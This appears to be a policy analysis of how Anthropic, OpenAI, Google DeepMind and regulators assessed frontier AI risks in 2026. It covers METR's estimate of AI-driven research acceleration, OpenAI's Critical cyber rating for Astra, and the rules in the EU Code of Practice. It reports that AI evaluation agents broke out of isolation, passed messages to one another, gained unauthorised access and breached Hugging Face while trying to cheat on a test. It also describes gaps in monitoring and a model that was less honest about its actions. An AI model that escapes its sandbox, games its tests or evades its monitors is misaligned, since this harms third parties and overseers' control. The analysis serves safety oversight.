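METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but its argument did not address dramatic acceleration. A better survey would not have fixed this. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, the model would not have replaced the research staff, yet progress might speed up enormously. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before research in fields such as biology.

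METR accepted the "very low" rating because of evidence from elsewhere. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Public use provides evidence only about released models. By the summer the models that mattered were internal, and nobody outside Anthropic can observe how an internal model affects the pace of research.

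### When the tests ran out

By August, even Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, which left the company less sure of its "low" rating for automated research, as ai.rud.is noted. Anthropic had to look for the effects of automation in its own output.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it counts lines and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure was still informative. If each line was as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. Kwa's estimate depends heavily on the assumption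 about quality and concision, because AI models can easily write long code where a person would write short code.

Anthropic also tracks its models on the AECI, its version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. By its own fit, its best models gained about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, in April, was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Model 2, the internal model in the August report, added little to this. thezvi calculated that its 1.5-point lead was worth about a month of progress, even though it had done much better than its predecessors on the test of replacing Anthropic's researchers. thezvi guessed that Anthropic had built Model 2 for research and had not given it the general skills that the index measures. If so, the index would not capture the kind of improvement the threshold concerns.

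Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had concluded AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also invited METR to examine the claim.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the company's algorithmic efficiency, the computing power used in training, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and counts of merged code. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

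In its central calculation, METR compared how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on the other evidence as well, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

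That range is wider than it sounds, because progress compounds. With the 9-fold baseline from Anthropic's policy, it would look like this:

| Pace relative to baseline | Effective scale-up in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 9-fold |
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 17-fold |
| 1.5 (low end of the AECI interval) | 27-fold |
| 1.9 (AECI estimate) | 65-fold |
| 2 (Anthropic's threshold) | 81-fold |
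| 2.8 (high end of the AECI interval) | 470-fold |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 729-fold |

The unreleased models made a considerable difference to METR's estimate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Two documents that Anthropic published with its models that autumn had given lower estimates of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's was higher because it included newer models. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that the underlying pace had not changed, an argument that fails once the internal models are included.

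METR then asked what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that the growth of training compute had not sped up, which ruled out the most obvious explanation. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), METR next reasoned that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed.

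In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

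Both figures could be true if, for example, AI does half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before. A 100-hour job would then take 50 hours plus about 4, so the researcher would finish it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

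Infobae also reports why METR thinks its estimate might be wrong. The AECI measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would matter because the policy requires a doubling of the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's proper baseline was a quarter faster than the one METR measured, an acceleration of 1.9 times would shrink to about 1.5. But further automation of research could make the estimate too low.

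METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, having changed its mind several times as new information came in. People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet make the most important contributions by itself, though there were signs that this might soon change.

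On the same day, METR published its review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August report. METR compared the public version with the private one and with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", the news site KSL reported. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the review, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

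That reading is plausible, but METR's numbers are too uncertain to confirm it or rule it out. The central estimate is just under 2, the interval extends well above and below that, and the baseline is open to doubt. Still, when the company told the public in August that it was short of a doubling, it should have said how close it might be.

### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed material. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data.

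Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the executive responsible for its safety policy, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that a precise account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and that it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that concerned METR.

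This is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, since describing a cheaper way to train models, if Anthropic had found one, could help every rival. It is weaker for hiding measurements. KSL reports that the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and those estimates would tell a competitor much less about how to match Anthropic's pace. The company also has its own reasons for secrecy. McCandlish referred to commercial sensitivity, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

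thezvi thought that METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could make in public, and suggested that Congress should subpoena the full report. An outsider cannot tell whether the hidden evidence would strengthen the case or, because it was ambiguous, weaken it. The public estimate of 1.9 can stand largely by itself, since anyone can follow the comparison of slopes. The attribution to AI is the part that readers must take on trust, and Anthropic's threshold depends on that as well as on speed.

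### Crossing the threshold in advance

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. A company files an S-1 with US regulators before it first sells shares. Anthropic said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

The policy attaches the same consequences to an expected doubling as to an observed one, so the distinction makes little difference to what Anthropic must do next. It matters more for judging whether the company announced the doubling late. If Anthropic had already doubled its pace by October, as Cotra believed, it crossed the threshold before announcing it, but if it only expects to double it, the announcement was early.

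An early announcement gives the company more time to put in place the protections that take longest. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research projects to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Some of that monitoring already exists. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked each action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

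The AECI scores began to rise faster around October 2025, and a year later METR's interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that waited until the whole interval was above 2 might spend another year collecting data. If the pace had doubled, capabilities would advance as much in that year as they previously did in two. The policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling, so a forecast can bring the protections forward but cannot delay them.

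The threshold is weak because "expect" comes with no date or probability. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of a doubling within six months expects it, and so does someone who is nearly sure it will happen within ten years. Almost everyone who believes that AI will one day do most research could say that the threshold has been met, and a company that wanted to avoid the consequences could say that it doesn't expect a doubling. EU rules require developers to estimate when a model will reach the next risk tier, and an estimated date would be just as useful here.

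It is also unclear which model the announcement covers. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the threshold is "highly capable". If a Risk Report covers such a model and the report's public version omits information an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to at least one external reviewer, who publishes an assessment. The label also matters for Anthropic's conditional promise to delay development. But the company based its announcement on future models, which cannot appear in a Risk Report until they exist. If no present model counts as highly capable, the announcement does not by itself oblige Anthropic to have its next report reviewed. Anthropic could resolve this by naming the models its decision applies to.

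### Checking the forecast

Testing the forecast later requires setting a criterion for success now. The simplest criterion would fix an index, a baseline and a date. Anthropic's old trend on the AECI was 13.6 points a year, so a doubled pace would add about 27 points by November 2027. After six months, the doubled pace would put the index less than 7 points above the old trend, not much more than the amount by which Mythos Preview alone exceeded that trend. After a year the gap would be nearly 14 points, enough to distinguish a doubling from no change, but not from a pace 1.9 times the old one.

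The analyst should also choose the shape of the curve in advance, because someone who chose it after seeing the results could make most forecasts look good. Epoch AI, in its work on whether AI progress has accelerated, compares a straight line, a line that bends once, and curves that steepen continuously, such as a quadratic or an exponential. A line that bent in October 2025 and a curve that has been steepening all along may fit the past about equally well. But if the bent line is right, the pace will stay at roughly double, and if the curve is right, it will keep rising.

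Benchmarks may saturate before the date arrives, as Anthropic's task tests did, so it would help to track the work itself. Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its AI research is automated. According to Business Today, the share that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated the company's data to Claude leading its research by mid-2027, and perhaps to near-full automation by the end of that year. These predictions are bold, but their dates make them testable. However, the share of work that AI leads does not measure the speed of research, and Anthropic acknowledges the problem of using AI to judge AI-produced work.

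Checking whether AI caused a change in Anthropic's pace of research will be harder than checking the pace itself. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, and experiments that might show it are becoming difficult to run. When METR tried to repeat its trial with developers, the spread of AI use skewed which developers and tasks it could study, and it had to redesign the experiment. Monthly records of headcount, computing power and algorithmic efficiency would at least let a reviewer rule out other explanations, as METR did for computing power.

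A forecast can also fail because people act on it. In September, Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. If Anthropic slowed down and the doubling did not happen, that would not make the forecast foolish. The forecast therefore needs a stated condition, such as Anthropic continuing to spend on research at its present rate.

Anthropic could keep its scores secret and still have its forecasts checked. The material it showed METR included forecasts of how a future model would score. METR could keep those forecasts until the model exists, then publish how many of the results fell within the range Anthropic had predicted.

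## Threshold assessments at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the 2026 incidents

Anthropic now assesses its risk mainly through written argument and keeps thresholds as triggers for particular plans, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind still build their whole assessments around thresholds. They describe dangerous abilities in advance, test new models for them, and use the results to decide which safeguards each model needs. In August and September 2026, OpenAI applied its highest threshold for the first time. A few weeks earlier, its models had broken into another company's computers, and OpenAI had not assigned that level to any of the models responsible.

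### From test scores to a rating

OpenAI formally tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions, announced in April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Three categories qualified, and OpenAI set two levels for each.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
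| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
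| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model at OpenAI's High level could expand existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could create new routes, so only the Critical level calls for safeguards during development. For self-improvement, the Critical level implies AI progress at about five times the 2024 pace, far above the doubling at which Anthropic acts.

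OpenAI may put dangers that fail one of the conditions on a list of research categories, which it studies without setting levels. The list includes models copying themselves to other computers, hiding their abilities or undermining safeguards. Requiring that a danger be measurable is practical, because nobody can enforce a threshold without a test for it, but it leaves the least understood dangers without a threshold.

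To rate a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it can repeat on many versions of the model. A score above a chosen mark suggests that the model may have reached a level. Experts then investigate more deeply, for example by having the model work on real software. An internal advisory group weighs the evidence and recommends a rating to the company's leaders. The group does not apply a formula, so two careful groups could rate the same model differently.

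*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for writing almost nothing in the framework about the tests themselves and for not yet having worked out how it would respond to a Critical model. When such a model arrived, the company had to decide much of its response in a few weeks.

### Google DeepMind's sequence

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

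Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold set far enough below the critical level that no model should get from one to the other between tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would reach the critical level at a score of 60%, that scores rise by 5 points a month and that the company tests every three months. A model could gain 15 points between tests, so the alert threshold would have to be 45% or lower. If the pace of progress doubled, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, the company would have to lower the threshold to 30% or test every six weeks.

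After an alert, Google DeepMind examines the model's inherent risk, including whether the model has reached the critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections.

If a model reaches the level, staff build mitigations, such as filters and stronger security for the weights, and then try to defeat them. They describe the remaining risk in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind makes the model generally available only if an internal governance body decides that this risk is acceptable. For automated AI research, the company also requires a safety case before large-scale internal deployment.

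Google DeepMind's alert gives the company extra time, which OpenAI's two levels do not formally provide. In 2026, OpenAI improvised something similar by acting before it was sure of a rating.

### Rating Astra

OpenAI had treated its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that after a few days of tests the company could not rule out that Sol's successor, Astra, was Critical.

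That wording reversed the burden of proof. OpenAI did not confirm the rating until 1 September, so if staff had needed proof before acting, the stronger safeguards could have come 25 days later. Instead, OpenAI immediately paused any internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses in which the model acted as an agent. If Astra had turned out to be only High, the mistake would have caused some delay. That seems reasonable, since the opposite mistake would have left a Critical model running under weaker controls.

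The evidence for the final rating came from several kinds of test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

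One route to the Critical level requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI did not explain why a browser and an operating system counted as "many". *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that success on its second-hardest class of challenges rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, and that neither model solved any in the hardest class. That result doesn't refute the rating, because a model can be extremely dangerous without solving the hardest problems testers can devise, but it does show that the rating rested on judgement.

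OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, having concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. At those rates, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 59% of the time against Astra and more than 99% of the time against Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring. But the calculation shows why a refusal rate cannot replace an estimate of residual risk, which OpenAI did not publish.

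Evidence about the model's own behaviour was mixed. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems when their task was too hard, Sol attacked them 56% of the time and Astra never did. But later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

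### The test that was supposed to last

AISI published a more direct check of the rating on 1 December. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no attack route planted by its designers, and the models received only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network.

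GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it completed, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median cost of a successful run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20.

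This is close to the second route to the Critical level, in which a model devises and carries out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI thought the result supported OpenAI's rating. The main doubt is whether the network counts as hardened. It had automated defences but no people responding to the attack, AISI had switched off one protection for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

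AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, but they were still too low. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also expects openly downloadable models to match Astra's abilities during 2027. OpenAI's safeguards don't cover other developers' models, so they will do less to limit the overall danger once that happens.

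AISI and OpenAI both tested models with safeguards reduced or switched off, because testers learn little about a model's inherent risk if it refuses to attack anything. This makes the assessment itself dangerous. AISI ran Zero Energy offline and monitored the models separately. In July, OpenAI did not take enough precautions of this kind.

### The July breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the isolation while looking for a way to pass the test. They exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of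 private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

An internal research model, which OpenAI calls IM1 and never meant to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a model from the same family as Astra also gained unauthorised administrator credentials in a separate test. OpenAI's statement that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face breach is compatible with this, but it could easily reassure readers too much.

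In late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. The security team repaired it and let the evaluations resume, but the leaders handling the problem did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. Agents were communicating again by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, more than seven weeks after staff had first seen the behaviour.

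OpenAI traced the agents' conduct partly to training, which had rewarded some kinds of cheating, and partly to the tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier approaches the longer they worked. Others noticed what was happening and declined to take part.

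These evaluations also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the models its customers use. In later tests, the company found that its production software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but had not run them on these evaluations.

METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately, though OpenAI redacted some of their findings and neither group checked OpenAI's own report. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its past evaluation runs and found three previously unrecognised incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems.

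### The pauses and what followed

OpenAI stopped work several times in the following months, for different reasons.

| When | What stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | To strengthen the research systems |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Possible Critical rating |
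| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | To set higher standards for its training environment |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |

OpenAI disclosed the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and promised to extend the Preparedness Framework across training and release. In September, a research model working on a search task queried a public chatbot through a gap in the internet restrictions. OpenAI then halted its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Also in September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was less honest with users about its actions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due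 to Safety Worries* (2026).

When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no live internet access. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal deployment, and another before release. During research, when staff know least about a model's alignment, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to staff tools and then to customers, safety depends more on its alignment, so the reviews must cover the safeguards at each stage as well as the model. Under the older rules, a rating below Critical did not require any specific safeguards during development.

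OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases like those used in other industries an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines covered only this type of training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and included tamper-proof records of what agents do. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* later reported that every research task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. OpenAI has not published these documents, so outsiders can't tell how close they come to the standard used for aircraft or nuclear plants.

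The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as is needed to run the models it watches. If it raises a top-priority alert and responders cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI replayed the July activity through the system, which raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test because OpenAI had used the breach to improve its monitors. The September event was a fairer test, since nobody had tuned the system on it. The monitor flagged that event within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

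### Had anyone assessed this scenario?

OpenAI's published summary of the breach mentions no earlier assessment that contained such a scenario. The company knew about most of the factors involved. Researchers had been writing for a decade about models cheating on their tasks, and OpenAI had tested the isolated environment before using it. But the company does not seem to have considered what would happen if many agents faced impossible tasks with weak safeguards and found a way to pool their work.

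The design of the Preparedness Framework made this easier to miss. Undermining safeguards was a research category, so it had no threshold. OpenAI has described Astra as the first model it designated Critical, so IM1 did not trigger the requirement for safeguards during development. OpenAI's other policy, its May 2026 legal framework, applied to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal ones.

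OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and the largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous activities. It left some other work unmonitored, including these evaluations. That choice was a mistaken risk assessment. The mistake is understandable, because people think of evaluations as a way to discover danger and may forget that running them can also be dangerous.

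A reverse stress test might have helped. Staff could have started by supposing that an OpenAI test had harmed another company, then worked back to what would have to go wrong. The agents would need a route out, a reason to take it and enough time before anyone noticed. OpenAI could have checked each of these in June. That list is easier to write in hindsight, but the exercise doesn't require anyone to predict the particular flaws that the agents used.

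Google DeepMind's written framework had come closer to covering what the July agents did. Since February 2025, it had included levels for models able to evade human control through secret reasoning about their situation. But that scenario concerns a model that hides its aims, whereas these agents wrote openly about what they were doing in text that nobody was reading.

On 20 July, after the breach, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a different internal model, built for long tasks, that had failed in ways the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on the failures. This is a sensible way to learn as long as the failures stay small.

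### What near misses can show

None of the 2026 incidents was a catastrophe under any definition in use. Hugging Face suffered a real loss, but it was far below even California's low damage threshold. For an assessor estimating the chance of a catastrophe, the incidents are mostly near misses, and they are the closest thing the industry has to loss data.

The incidents can help estimate how often models escape from tests. Anthropic found three in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 16,000 to one in 230,000, even if the search missed nothing. The rate also applies to a mixture of past models and tasks, and a stronger model working on impossible tasks might escape far more often. In the July breach, agents from many runs worked together, so the number of incidents per run would be a poor measure of the risk. Anthropic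 found its cases only by searching, so a company that reports no incidents may not have looked for them.

The incidents are much less informative about how often an escape would lead to a catastrophe. The July breach, the September event, Anthropic's three cases and an incident in AISI's own testing make six escapes, none of which led to one. If each had the same independent chance of doing so, this record would rule out only chances above 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 escapes without a catastrophe, and models would change so much in the meantime that the early cases would no longer be relevant.

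Near misses are more useful for finding out which safeguards fail together. Suppose isolation fails once in 100 tests and monitoring misses one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed escape should happen once in 10,000 tests. But in July, the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations, and the customer safeguards were missing too. With no monitoring, the chance of an unnoticed escape in this example rises to one in 100. Assessors who learn that several protections were missing from the same place should stop multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent.

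What limited the damage also matters. If a safeguard did, the near miss is some evidence that the safeguard will work again. If the agents' goal merely happened to be harmless, the near miss should raise the estimated risk, because it shows what they could have done with a worse goal. In July, the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and no safeguard at OpenAI stopped them before they entered Hugging Face. In September, the monitor worked quickly, but only after the model had reached the internet, so the event is evidence that OpenAI's monitoring is effective but its isolation is not.

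## Assessments the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic decided largely for themselves how to assess the 2026 incidents and how much to publish. Two laws in force in December 2026 limit that choice. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most advanced models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU, California and New York all let companies do the assessments themselves, but they differ in how much they specify and in who can read the results.

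### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced models, and presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page includes the part on systemic risk and a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

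A company starts by listing the risks its model might create for public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The list must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no thresholds for manipulation. For each risk, the company then writes scenarios in which the harm could happen.

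Next the company gathers evidence. Some of it is not specific to the model, such as records of past incidents, forecasts of computing power and interviews with experts. The rest comes from testing the model, including open-ended tests to catch unexpected behaviour. In risk modelling, the company uses this evidence to build a threat model for each scenario.

A signatory must then estimate how probable and how severe the harm is, but the Code allows verbal estimates, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Anthropic's verbal ratings would meet this requirement. The Code also allows numerical ranges, which can be nearly as imprecise. A company that put the yearly probability of an attack at 0.1% to 1% and the damage at €1 billion to €10 billion would be estimating an expected loss of between €1 million and €100 million a year. An outsider could still challenge those figures more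 easily than the word "unlikely". Signatories must also use estimation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. If somebody develops a credible way to quantify these risks, a company that relies on words alone may struggle to defend its estimates.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company divides it into tiers based mainly on what models can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the company's current models haven't reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had no such tier for cybersecurity since September, when GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, the higher of its two levels. To satisfy the Code, OpenAI needs a higher tier, either in that framework or in its separate legal framework.

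The company must also leave a safety margin for changes in the model's abilities after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tier begins at a test score of 60%, that testers may be missing 5 points of a model's ability, and that better tools could add 8 points before the next assessment. The company should then treat a model that scores 47% as if it had reached the tier. For safeguards, suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, which leaves 5% of the risk. If there is also a 10% chance that someone has unknowingly switched it off, the expected remaining risk is 14.5%, nearly three times as much. Anthropic's contractor platforms show that this can happen. The Code does not say how large a margin should be.

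A signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold or recall it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose how much risk to accept but must define their criteria in advance so that they cannot adjust them just before a launch. This protection is limited because a company may revise its framework, but it must record how and why it did so and give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, the new version within five business days.

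### When the next tier will arrive

Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts that they produce with other companies. In 2025 METR published a template framework, based on the Code, with a section for these estimates.

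The Code's forecasting requirement goes further than Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which involves no date. It also covers models that a company never releases, since the Code refers to when a company will "have" the model. A company might forecast a 20% chance of reaching its next cybersecurity tier by June 2027 and a 70% chance by June 2028. With ten companies and four compulsory risks, the AI Office would hold 40 such forecasts. If events that companies rated at 20% happened half the time, the AI Office would know, without waiting for a catastrophe, that the industry was underestimating its own progress.

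The estimates can become outdated, because a company need only review its framework once a year unless it has reason to think something important has changed. The Model Report that a company files on each model is more current. It must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ, and what new safeguards the company intends to add. Anthropic's August Risk Report had no comparable projection.

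The company must also name in its Model Report foreseeable conditions under which its case for going ahead would no longer hold. This is the closest any of the three regimes comes to requiring a reverse stress test. For the argument in Anthropic's August report, one such condition would be the discovery of important systems that the company's monitoring does not cover.

The AI Office receives an unredacted Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, although it may let a company acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. Companies normally update the report at least every six months for the strongest models on the market. The public gets only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Much therefore depends on how well the AI Office can understand the reports. When the Code came out, its lead drafters called for the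 office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development.

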